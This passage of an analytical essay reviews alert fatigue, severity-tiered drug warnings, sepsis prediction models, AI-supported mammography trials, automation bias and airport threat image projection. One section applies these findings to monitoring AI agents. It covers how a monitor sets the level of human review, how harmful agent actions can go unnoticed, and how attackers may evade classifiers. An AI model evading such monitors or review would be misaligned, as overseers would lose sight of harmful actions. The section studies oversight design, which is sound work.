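Alert fatigue has at least two possible causes, with different remedies. Clinicians may get too many uninformative warnings to pick out the useful ones, in which case the hospital should send fewer. Or they may become desensitised to a particular warning after seeing it repeatedly. Retiring old warnings or changing how they look might then help.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of primary-care clinics in and around New York. The records covered January 2010 to June 2013 and contained 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a vaccination was due) and 326,000 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders. Acceptance of drug warnings was below 1%, which left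 little room for it to fall, so most of the useful evidence comes from the reminders.

Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats (the same reminder, to the same clinician, about the same patient, within a year). Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder.

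If acceptance drops by 30% with each additional reminder, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five, so the number accepted per visit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 to 0.49. The clinicians in the study received a median of 3.2 reminders per visit.

This calculation holds only if the extra reminders caused the drop. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and found that clinicians accepted reminders almost twice as often for each additional drug warning they received per visit, whereas overload would be expected to lower acceptance. The researchers suspect an unmeasured difference between the patients, such as how many medicines they took. If such a difference can nearly double acceptance, another could account for a 30% fall.

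To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. They conclude that the data support overload more than desensitisation. I would put this less firmly, because six reminders are few and clinicians who already received over 4,000 a year may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before these six arrived. In an earlier study that they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

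The two explanations also overlap. Ancker and colleagues count repeated warnings as overload because they seldom tell the clinician anything new, but growing tired of the same message could equally be called desensitisation. In either case, the remedy is to repeat warnings less often. Once a clinician had overridden a drug warning about a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats, so silencing those repeats would have lost almost nothing, provided that the software warned them again when the patient's condition changed.

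### Warnings tiered by severity

Another remedy is to make the dangerous warnings harder to dismiss than the trivial ones. Brigham and Women's used such a system in its outpatient clinics until 2015, which Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts after Conversion*, describe:

- For the most severe interactions, a red box blocked the order until the doctor cancelled one of the drugs. This is called a hard stop.
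- For moderate interactions, including warfarin with ciprofloxacin, a yellow box let the doctor continue after giving a reason.
- For minor interactions, a line of text appeared at the top of the screen and needed no answer.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same interaction-checking service, but only one of them tiered its warnings. Over a year, the two centres produced 71,350 warnings for inpatients.

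| Warnings | Accepted, tiered site | Accepted, untiered site |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The tiered site used hard stops for its most severe warnings, so doctors could not override them, and the 100% acceptance rate in the table doesn't measure their attention. The moderate warnings are better evidence, since doctors could override those and still accepted them nearly three times as often as doctors at the site without tiers.

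Even that comparison has only one hospital on each side. The difference is far too large to be chance variation among warnings, but the hospitals may also have differed in their staff, patients or training, and more warnings from the same two hospitals would not rule that out. Wright and colleagues describe the same figures as a change within one system after it introduced tiers, which would be stronger evidence, but Paterno and colleagues report a comparison between sites.

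Wright and colleagues studied the opposite change, which the Brigham made on 31 May 2015 when it replaced its own software with a commercial system from Epic. As the hospital set it up, warnings in all three tiers interrupted the doctor and differed only in colour, icon and label. They appeared together when the doctor signed the orders, and the doctor could dismiss them all with a single click. Interruptions about drug interactions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of the most severe warnings fell from 100% to 8.4%, and of moderate ones from 29.3% to 7.5%.

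The new database contained many more interactions, some of them unimportant, but acceptance also fell for the same drug pairs. For warfarin and ciprofloxacin, it fell from 31.7% to 17.9%.

In March 2016 the hospital hid the lowest tier unless a doctor asked to see it, which halved the interaction warnings. Acceptance of the most severe warnings rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Wright and colleagues infer that volume explains only part of the collapse in acceptance, and that the loss of tiers, the late timing and the single click probably matter more. The inference is reasonable, but the total number of warnings fell by much less than half, from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders, because doctors also received warnings about doses, allergies and pregnancy. Trust may also take longer than six months to recover.

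The single click is a useful caution about batching: unlike a coding agent's plan, the Epic screen combined several unrelated decisions into one button.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study of hospital staff, also describes problems with timing. Staff quickly dismissed warnings that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. One participant reported no fatigue, saying the alerts were too poor to rely on. In a survey that asked only about fatigue, that answer would have looked like a good result.

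Hard stops suit the few drug combinations that no patient should ever receive. Elsewhere they would block doctors who have a good reason to prescribe the combination. Even the list of combinations that should never be given may be too broad. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found no harm in 43 cases where doctors overrode a warning about a contraindicated pair. With so few cases, though, the true rate of harm could still be about 7%.

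Software can also learn which warnings to suppress. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review from 2026, reports that this approach, like tiering and compulsory reasons for overrides, has so far proved feasible in single-site studies. A program that learns from raw overrides will learn doctors' mistakes, as AACT can learn analysts'. According to CRICO, the intensive-care study recommended suppressing warnings that doctors override *appropriately*, so someone has to keep reading charts to judge which overrides are appropriate.

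### Predicting sepsis

Drug warnings mostly follow fixed rules, while sepsis warnings increasingly come from machine learning. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. A prediction model uses a patient's records to update a risk score every few minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

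*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model at the time. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. It gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

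Many of the correct alerts were unnecessary because staff had already begun treatment. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 of the 6,971 stays with an alert.

Epic disputed the findings. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers replied that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

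Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, in four health systems. They set the threshold in each health system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it scored.

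| Health system | Threshold score | False-alarm rate | Precision per patient | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% | 35 | 30% |
| Oregon | 29 | 12% | 26% | 26 | 15% |
| Emory | 37 | 6% | 25% | 22 | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% | 21 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its precision at this hit rate was roughly double. The two workload columns differ so much because the first counts each patient once, while the second counts every score above the threshold, and the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce interruptions, consistent with Ancker and colleagues' findings on repeats, but would not make individual alerts more accurate.

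The hit rate is lower when the last column is taken into account. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the evaluation left out patients who developed sepsis before then. If these patients count as misses, the share caught falls from 60% to 42% in Michigan and to 54% at Emory.

### Missed patients against interruptions

A hospital that wants to catch more than 60% of sepsis cases can lower the alert threshold, but this will also increase false alarms. The signal-detection formulas introduced earlier give a rough estimate of the increase. Michigan's hit rate of 0.60 and false-alarm rate of 0.17 correspond to a d′ of about 1.21. Holding d′ fixed and changing only the threshold gives the following results for 1,000 patients, 41 of whom develop sepsis.

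| Hit rate | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | Patients with a false alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16 | 25 | 69 | 19% |
| 60% (measured) | 25 | 16 | 163 | 13% |
| 80% | 33 | 8 | 343 | 9% |

Raising the share of sepsis patients caught from 40% to 60% adds about 11 false alarms for each additional patient caught. Going from 60% to 80% adds about 22. Both increases might be justified for a disease that kills, if staff kept responding as before. But suppose that nurses act on 90% of alerts at the middle threshold and only 60% at the lowest, because there are twice as many. The hospital would then treat 48% of its sepsis patients in response to an alert at the lowest threshold, compared with 54% at the middle one.

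A better model avoids some of this trade-off. At MetroHealth, the same 60% hit rate came with false alarms for about 4% of patients without sepsis, a quarter of Michigan's rate. The model did better at sites where more patients had sepsis on arrival or soon after, which is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay. One hospital also cannot simply use another's threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would miss more than 40% of the scored cases in Michigan, where catching 60% required a threshold of 14.

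### Whether patients do better

Wong and colleagues did not design the 2026 evaluation to measure deaths. They also warn that an alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which help classify the patient as a sepsis case and make the alert look correct. Rates of sepsis stayed steady after the new model was introduced, so this effect was probably small.

Evidence on survival comes from other systems. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis in a five-hospital study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. However, the study did not randomise response times. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, rates it at serious risk of bias, since staff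 may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill or on shifts with more nurses. Faster responses to very ill patients would make quick confirmation look less effective, because these patients are more likely to die, while better staffing would make it look more effective, because well-staffed wards probably lose fewer patients.

The other main study followed two emergency departments before and after they introduced an alert for nurses. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (2025) reports that the in-hospital death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share receiving the full recommended set of treatments rose by 5 points. The systematic review treats this as the sounder design because the researchers modelled what would have happened without the alert and adjusted for the season, the mix of patients and existing trends. However, a hospital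 may improve its sepsis care in other ways while introducing an alert, and a before-and-after study cannot fully separate the effects.

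## AI sorting of mammograms for human readers

The evidence is firmer for breast screening than for sepsis care because a Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two ways of reading their mammograms. The trial then waited two years to see which cancers had been missed.

### One reader or two

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one, and difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, radiologists find one extra cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings, and many countries are short of radiologists.

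An AI risk score can send the second radiologist to the images where cancer is most likely. In the Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a program called Transpara gave each woman's images a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of women would receive each score. The score determined who read the images and what they could see:

- For scores of 1 to 7, one radiologist read the images and saw the score.
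- For scores of 8 and 9, one radiologist read them and could also display marks around suspicious areas.
- For a score of 10, two radiologists read them, with the same marks available. The program flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of all images, and readers had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists saw the score from the start but saw the marks only after reading the images without them. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the reader. In signal detection theory, a high score should lower the reader's criterion and a low score should raise it, which makes sense if the score reliably indicates how common cancer is among such images. When the score is wrong, this influence is automation bias.

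### Fewer readings and more cancers

Software randomly assigned the women after their mammograms. The women and the staff who took the images did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did. The researchers could have stopped the trial after 80,000 women if AI-supported reading had found only about 3 cancers per 1,000. It found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for two readers without AI. The difference just missed statistical significance.

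*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on all the women. The last row of the table comes from the two-year follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
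| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The 44% fall in readings follows almost directly from the design, because about 92% of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two. The trial did not time the readings. Lång and colleagues estimated that the reduction among the first 80,000 women would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 readings an hour with or without AI.

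The 29% rise in cancers found (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) is more surprising, and there were only seven more false positives. MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the single reading together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. The marks may have more than made up for the loss of the second reader, in which case two readers with marks might have found even more cancers.

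The advantage also grew during the trial. Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones leaves 94 cancers among the last 13,000 or so women in the AI group, over 50% more than the 59 among a similar number in the other group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had got used to the system and perhaps trusted it more, though the increase could easily be chance. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could later lead to over-reliance.

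During the trial, readers recalled only 39% of the women the program flagged as at highest risk, despite instructions to recall nearly all of them.

In the interim results, the cancers found were concentrated among women with high scores. Readers found 208 cancers among 2,875 women with a score of 10, or about one per 14 women. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, they found six, or about one per 5,000. These lower-scoring women also accounted for 253 false positives, 41% of the total in the AI group. A single radiologist read each of their images knowing that the score was low, and the six cancers are only the ones that this radiologist noticed, so the results don't show that such images can go unread.

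### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years if no further screening is scheduled. Interval cancers can be used to check whether triage led to missed disease, because they are found independently of it. For example, a woman finds a lump, her doctor investigates it, and the diagnosis is entered in a cancer registry regardless of her mammogram's score. If the program had given low scores to visible cancers and the single readers had also judged those mammograms normal, interval cancers should have been more common in the AI group.

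*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers radiologists had found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had one reader under MASAI's rules.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the saved work, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, is just within that margin. The trial therefore supports the claim that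 AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but does not establish that it is better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases".

Many interval cancers are not reader errors, since some grow quickly after a truly normal mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which about 20–30% showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier image. At that rate, roughly 19 to 28 of the 93 interval cancers in the group without AI would have been visible misses. An 18% increase in interval cancers would have added 17 cases and still met the trial's margin. If all 17 were visible misses, the number of visible misses would have risen by 60–90%. The trial's best estimate is that interval cancers decreased with AI, but they are an imprecise measure of reader errors even with 100,000 women.

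Gommers and colleagues also report higher sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found. It was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). Two randomly assigned groups of nearly equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more diagnoses, with 76 more at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards.

Apart from chance, the remaining 65 have two likely explanations. AI-supported reading may have found cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening or later, which could help those women. It may also have found some that would never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, although none of the increase was in the low-grade kind most associated with overdiagnosis. If the AI mostly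 found cancers earlier, fewer should be found in the AI-supported group at the next round of screening.

The trial took place in one region of Sweden with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) adds that the readers had moderate to high experience, so the results may not hold for less experienced readers.

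### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites, kept both human readers (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use viewing software with AI support. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company whose staff took part in the study.

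The software labelled about 57% of examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist read these without help, and a warning appeared only if the radiologist judged the images unsuspicious. The warning marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

In the AI group, the safety net issued 2,233 warnings, about one for every 117 women. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. At least 9% of the warnings were therefore correct, which is high for such a rare disease. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may be slightly too strong, since the other radiologist might have flagged some of them independently. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were for women who had cancer.

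An examination counted as part of the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the software. Radiologists chose when to use it, and some read the examinations labelled "normal" in Vara's software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program worked better in consensus conferences. This put more of the easy examinations in the AI group. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave most weight to examinations that could plausibly have been read with or without the software, judging by the pair of readers and whether the AI had labelled the images "normal".

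| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

More than half of the main reported increase in cancer detection comes from the adjustment, and the finding that recalls did not rise also depends on it. The adjustment is sensible, and the results held up under several other methods, but it can only correct for measured differences. If radiologists also switched programs because of something they saw in the image, some bias would remain. As a check, the researchers looked for an effect where there should have been none and found one of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This makes a large bias less likely, but a moderate one is still possible. PRAIM therefore cannot establish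 that the AI caused the whole improvement, although the 204 cancers found after warnings are hard to explain any other way.

The study also cannot yet show whether the "normal" label led readers to miss cancers, because the results on interval cancers are not yet available. Among examinations that the AI judged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group, where at least one reader could see the label, and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group, where readers did not see it. The detection rate in the AI group was a little over half that in the control group. Automation bias would produce such a difference, but the numbers are small and unadjusted. Readers in the AI group recalled a slightly higher share of these women (1.2% against 1.1%), which does not suggest that they had stopped looking for cancer.

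Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled "normal", the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7% and radiologists in the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than those in the control group. The calculation includes only cancers that radiologists found, so it is open to the same objection as MASAI's count of six cancers among low-scoring examinations.

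### When the AI is wrong

MASAI and PRAIM measure the overall effect of an AI that is usually right. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the experiment mentioned earlier, tested what happens when the AI is wrong. The simulated AI suggested a category for each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

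| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of readers did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so a manager who looked only at those cases could not have told which readers could work without it. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the job, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI suggested a wrong one. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

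The drop may overstate the harm. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment had no comparison with unaided reading, so some of the 12 images may have been harder to read. A rating that is off by one category also does not always change what happens to the patient.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British screening programme read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They had been able to see many of these cancers when reading alone, but did not report them when the software did not mark them.

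Surprisingly, readers did better with the AI on 14 normal cases where it had wrongly marked something. Specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. Low suspicion scores on the marks may have reassured the readers. Alternatively, they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, since the AI round always came second and recalls fell for both kinds of case. That reluctance would also explain part of the drop in sensitivity. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise software companies to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding more marks, which were associated with longer reading times.

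These experiments are compatible with MASAI's good results. Suppose that an AI misses a share m of cancers, that readers' sensitivity drops by 32 percentage points on those, as in the British experiment, and that it rises by g points on the cancers the AI marks. The AI improves overall sensitivity when

(1 − m) × g > 32 × m

If the AI misses 10% of cancers, g only has to exceed about 3.6 points. In the British test set, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%), so g would have to exceed 17 points. The researchers chose the cases to include many AI errors, so the drop is weak evidence of average performance in a clinic. It still matters a great deal to the women whose cancers the AI misses, and to any programme that relies on its radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes.

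Most of the proposed remedies concern when the reader sees the AI's opinion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* suggests that radiologists record their own impression of the images before the AI's opinion appears. PRAIM's safety net already works this way, although its "normal" label does not. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists could not see its opinion. This protects their independence but saves no readings if both radiologists stay. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) also suggests showing readers the system's confidence and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Readers could also be trained against automation bias, as researchers have tried with overseers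 of other AI systems.

### Applying the method to AI agents

A company that uses a monitor to decide how closely people review its agents' actions could copy MASAI's design by randomly assigning actions to the old or new review rules and counting the harmful ones that come to light later in each group. It would soon have enough misses to compare the groups. MASAI needed two years of follow-up and about 90 interval cancers in each group. If reviewers at the company imagined earlier missed a fifth of its ten bad actions a day, there would be 90 misses in each group in about three months.

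Missed failures are harder to discover with AI agents than with mammograms. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms, and a registry records the diagnosis, but a leaked password may never come to light, or may surface too late for anyone to connect it to an agent's action. Later incidents would reveal only the failures that cause visible damage, so the company would also need random audits and seeded test items.

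Screening also has a settled definition of what the software should flag. A pathologist can examine tissue and say whether it is cancer, whereas the same command from a coding agent can be harmless or a serious violation depending on what the user authorised. Tumours do not change their appearance to get past a classifier, as an attacker might. The software still needs regular checking. A later version of MASAI's program gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, which would change who gets a second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its system at 12 British sites, the live images differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting. Companies replace agents and their monitors much more often than hospitals replace screening software, so the result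 of a trial of agent monitoring might be out of date before the follow-up ended.

MASAI's readers also differ from the programmers who answer agents' approval requests. Most of its 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and they could learn from the results of the women they recalled. The programmers are not specialists in reviewing requests, and Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through. Even specialists may tire, which is why a separate trial has tested the order in which they read mammograms. MASAI tested whether a screening programme could manage without a second specialist for most women, and at least one specialist still read every woman's mammograms. The trial therefore provides no direct support for letting low-scoring actions through with no human review, which most companies using agents would have to do.

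## Training and testing airport X-ray screeners

Breast-screening programmes learn of many missed cancers from registries, but airports need to find out whether screeners miss bombs before an attack happens. Real bombs are also so rare that screeners get almost no practice at finding them. Many airports therefore insert pictures of fictional threats into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. These seeded test items give screeners practice and feedback during ordinary work, and managers can use them to measure how many threats each screener catches.

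### How threat image projection works

Airports use a method called threat image projection (TIP). Software picks a passenger's bag at random and merges its X-ray image with a stored image of a threat, such as a bomb, so that the threat appears to be inside the bag. The screener sees only the combined image and has a limited time to respond.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the messages screeners can receive. If a screener raises the alarm about a projected bomb, a message reveals that it was a projection. If the screener clears the bag or runs out of time, a message reports a miss. Another message appears when a screener raises the alarm about a bag with no projected threat.

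Results accumulate for each screener and each threat. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) used a large European airport's records, which averaged about 376 responses to each fictional threat. Such records can show that the whole staff misses one kind of bomb, or that one screener misses knives that everyone else finds.

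*Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the United States combines threat image projection (TIP) with courses and other tests. Before screening anyone, new screeners had to complete 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours of on-the-job training, and pass certification tests. Managers checked TIP results every month and sent anyone below a target score to remedial training. Screeners also took annual tests of image reading and practical skills, and could lose their position after failing a component two or three times. Role players tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints about 6,500 times a year, and a screener who failed one of these covert tests had to retrain before returning to duty.

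The European Union's main rules are in Implementing Regulation 2015/1998. The 2015 version required X-ray operators either to have at least six hours of image-recognition training and testing every six months, or to train on the job through threat image projection (TIP) with a large image library. It also normally limited continuous viewing of cabin-baggage images to 20 minutes. The European Commission revised some of the measures on training, certification and recertification in 2025 and amended the regulation again in February 2026, so airports should take their training hours and test intervals from the current consolidated text.

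### Why people miss rare threats

TIP is also meant to counteract people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of simulated cancer screening, reports that the volunteers' miss rate rose about fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

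In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the test with guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of luggage. Misses again rose considerably when prevalence fell, this time from 50% to 2%, mainly because people shifted their criterion and became more reluctant to call anything a threat. In such experiments, people also tend to stop searching sooner when they find nothing.

This reluctance is a sensible response if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible. In signal detection theory, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes at prevalence p is

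c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

For a screener with a d′ of 2.5, the criterion that minimises total errors at 50% prevalence is 0, and the screener misses about 11% of threats. At 2% prevalence it is 1.56, and the screener misses about 62%. Among 1,000 bags, 20 of them with threats, this stricter criterion produces about 15 errors, including 12 misses. Keeping the criterion at 0 would reduce the misses to two but add more than 100 false alarms. An airport should prefer the second result because missing a bomb is much worse than searching a bag unnecessarily, but almost all the bags a screener sees are harmless.

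A follow-up in 2010 supports the explanation. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, a prevalence of 98% had the opposite effect and produced more false alarms. When the researchers varied prevalence smoothly over 1,000 trials, the criterion changed with it while d′ stayed the same.

Some misses in laboratory tasks are slips, in which people see the target but press the wrong key. With realistic luggage images, however, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones even when they could correct their last answer. Inattention may explain more of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public at 10% and 50% target prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If they are right, persuading screeners to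 flag more readily would solve only part of the problem.

An average detection rate can also hide poor detection of particular threats. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from Airport Scanner, a game in which players search bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A screener with a good overall TIP score may therefore be poor at finding an unusual bomb, which is one reason to record results by threat type.

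### Practice with common threats

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried in the 2007 experiments. They included having two people search together, forcing slower answers and adding more common targets. Only one remedy helped people find rare targets. It inserted short bursts of images with common targets and feedback between longer periods with rare targets and no feedback. False alarms also rose, as one would expect if the bursts mainly changed the criterion.

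The group later tested 125 newly trained American screeners as part of their final evaluation. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of images contained threats and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth block, half the images contained threats and the screeners received full feedback. In the fifth and last block, threats were rare again. The screeners did better when threats were common, so their training had not removed the effect of rarity. They also did better in the last block than in the first three, and flagged images more readily. This is encouraging, but some of the improvement could be ordinary practice, because the last block always came after four others.

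How common targets are when people receive feedback seems to matter a great deal. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) analysed more than 300,000 judgements from 803 users of a medical image-labelling app, who had to distinguish skin cancers from harmless moles in blocks of 80 images. Cancers made up either 20% or 50% of a block, and users either learned the right answer after each image or received no feedback.

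After a block with feedback, people were more willing to report cancer in the next block if 50% of the cases had been cancers, and less willing if 20% had been. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on responses in the next block.

A calculation shows how accurate feedback can have this effect. Suppose someone misjudges a quarter of the cancers and a quarter of the moles. At 20% prevalence, the block contains 16 cancers and 64 moles, so the feedback shows four missed cancers and 16 false alarms, and the person may conclude that they should report cancer less often. At 50% prevalence, the same person receives ten corrections of each kind.

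The effect was small to moderate, and Wolfe found no sign that it faded over the second block or over gaps of more than a day. This persistence is surprising because people in the 2010 experiment seemed to base their criterion on only the last two or three dozen images. It could mean that a practice session has lasting value, but both blocks in the 2022 study used the same task, and people might treat a training exercise and real work as different situations. The study also included almost no skin specialists. Because d′ barely changed from one block to the next, the practice made people readier to report cancer but no better at recognising it.

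Withholding feedback has its own risk. In some experiments, people who received no feedback broadened their idea of a target when targets became rare. When asked to pick out blue dots, for example, they began to call purplish dots blue. This broadening is less consistent than the reluctance to report rare targets that occurs with feedback. In Wolfe's study of skin images, rarity had no clear effect on the criterion when people received no feedback. Screeners at real checkpoints get partial feedback. A screener who flags a harmless bag soon learns of the mistake when a colleague opens it, but one who clears a bag with a knife in it probably never does. TIP provides some of the missing feedback.

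### Training away from the checkpoint

A computer course can show a screener more threats in an hour than TIP could reasonably insert into a day's work. In adaptive training, the program selects the next images based on what the trainee has missed. Selecting them well requires an understanding of what makes an image difficult. Schwaninger's research group in Switzerland concentrates on three features: the angle of the threat, how much other objects cover it, and the complexity of the bag.

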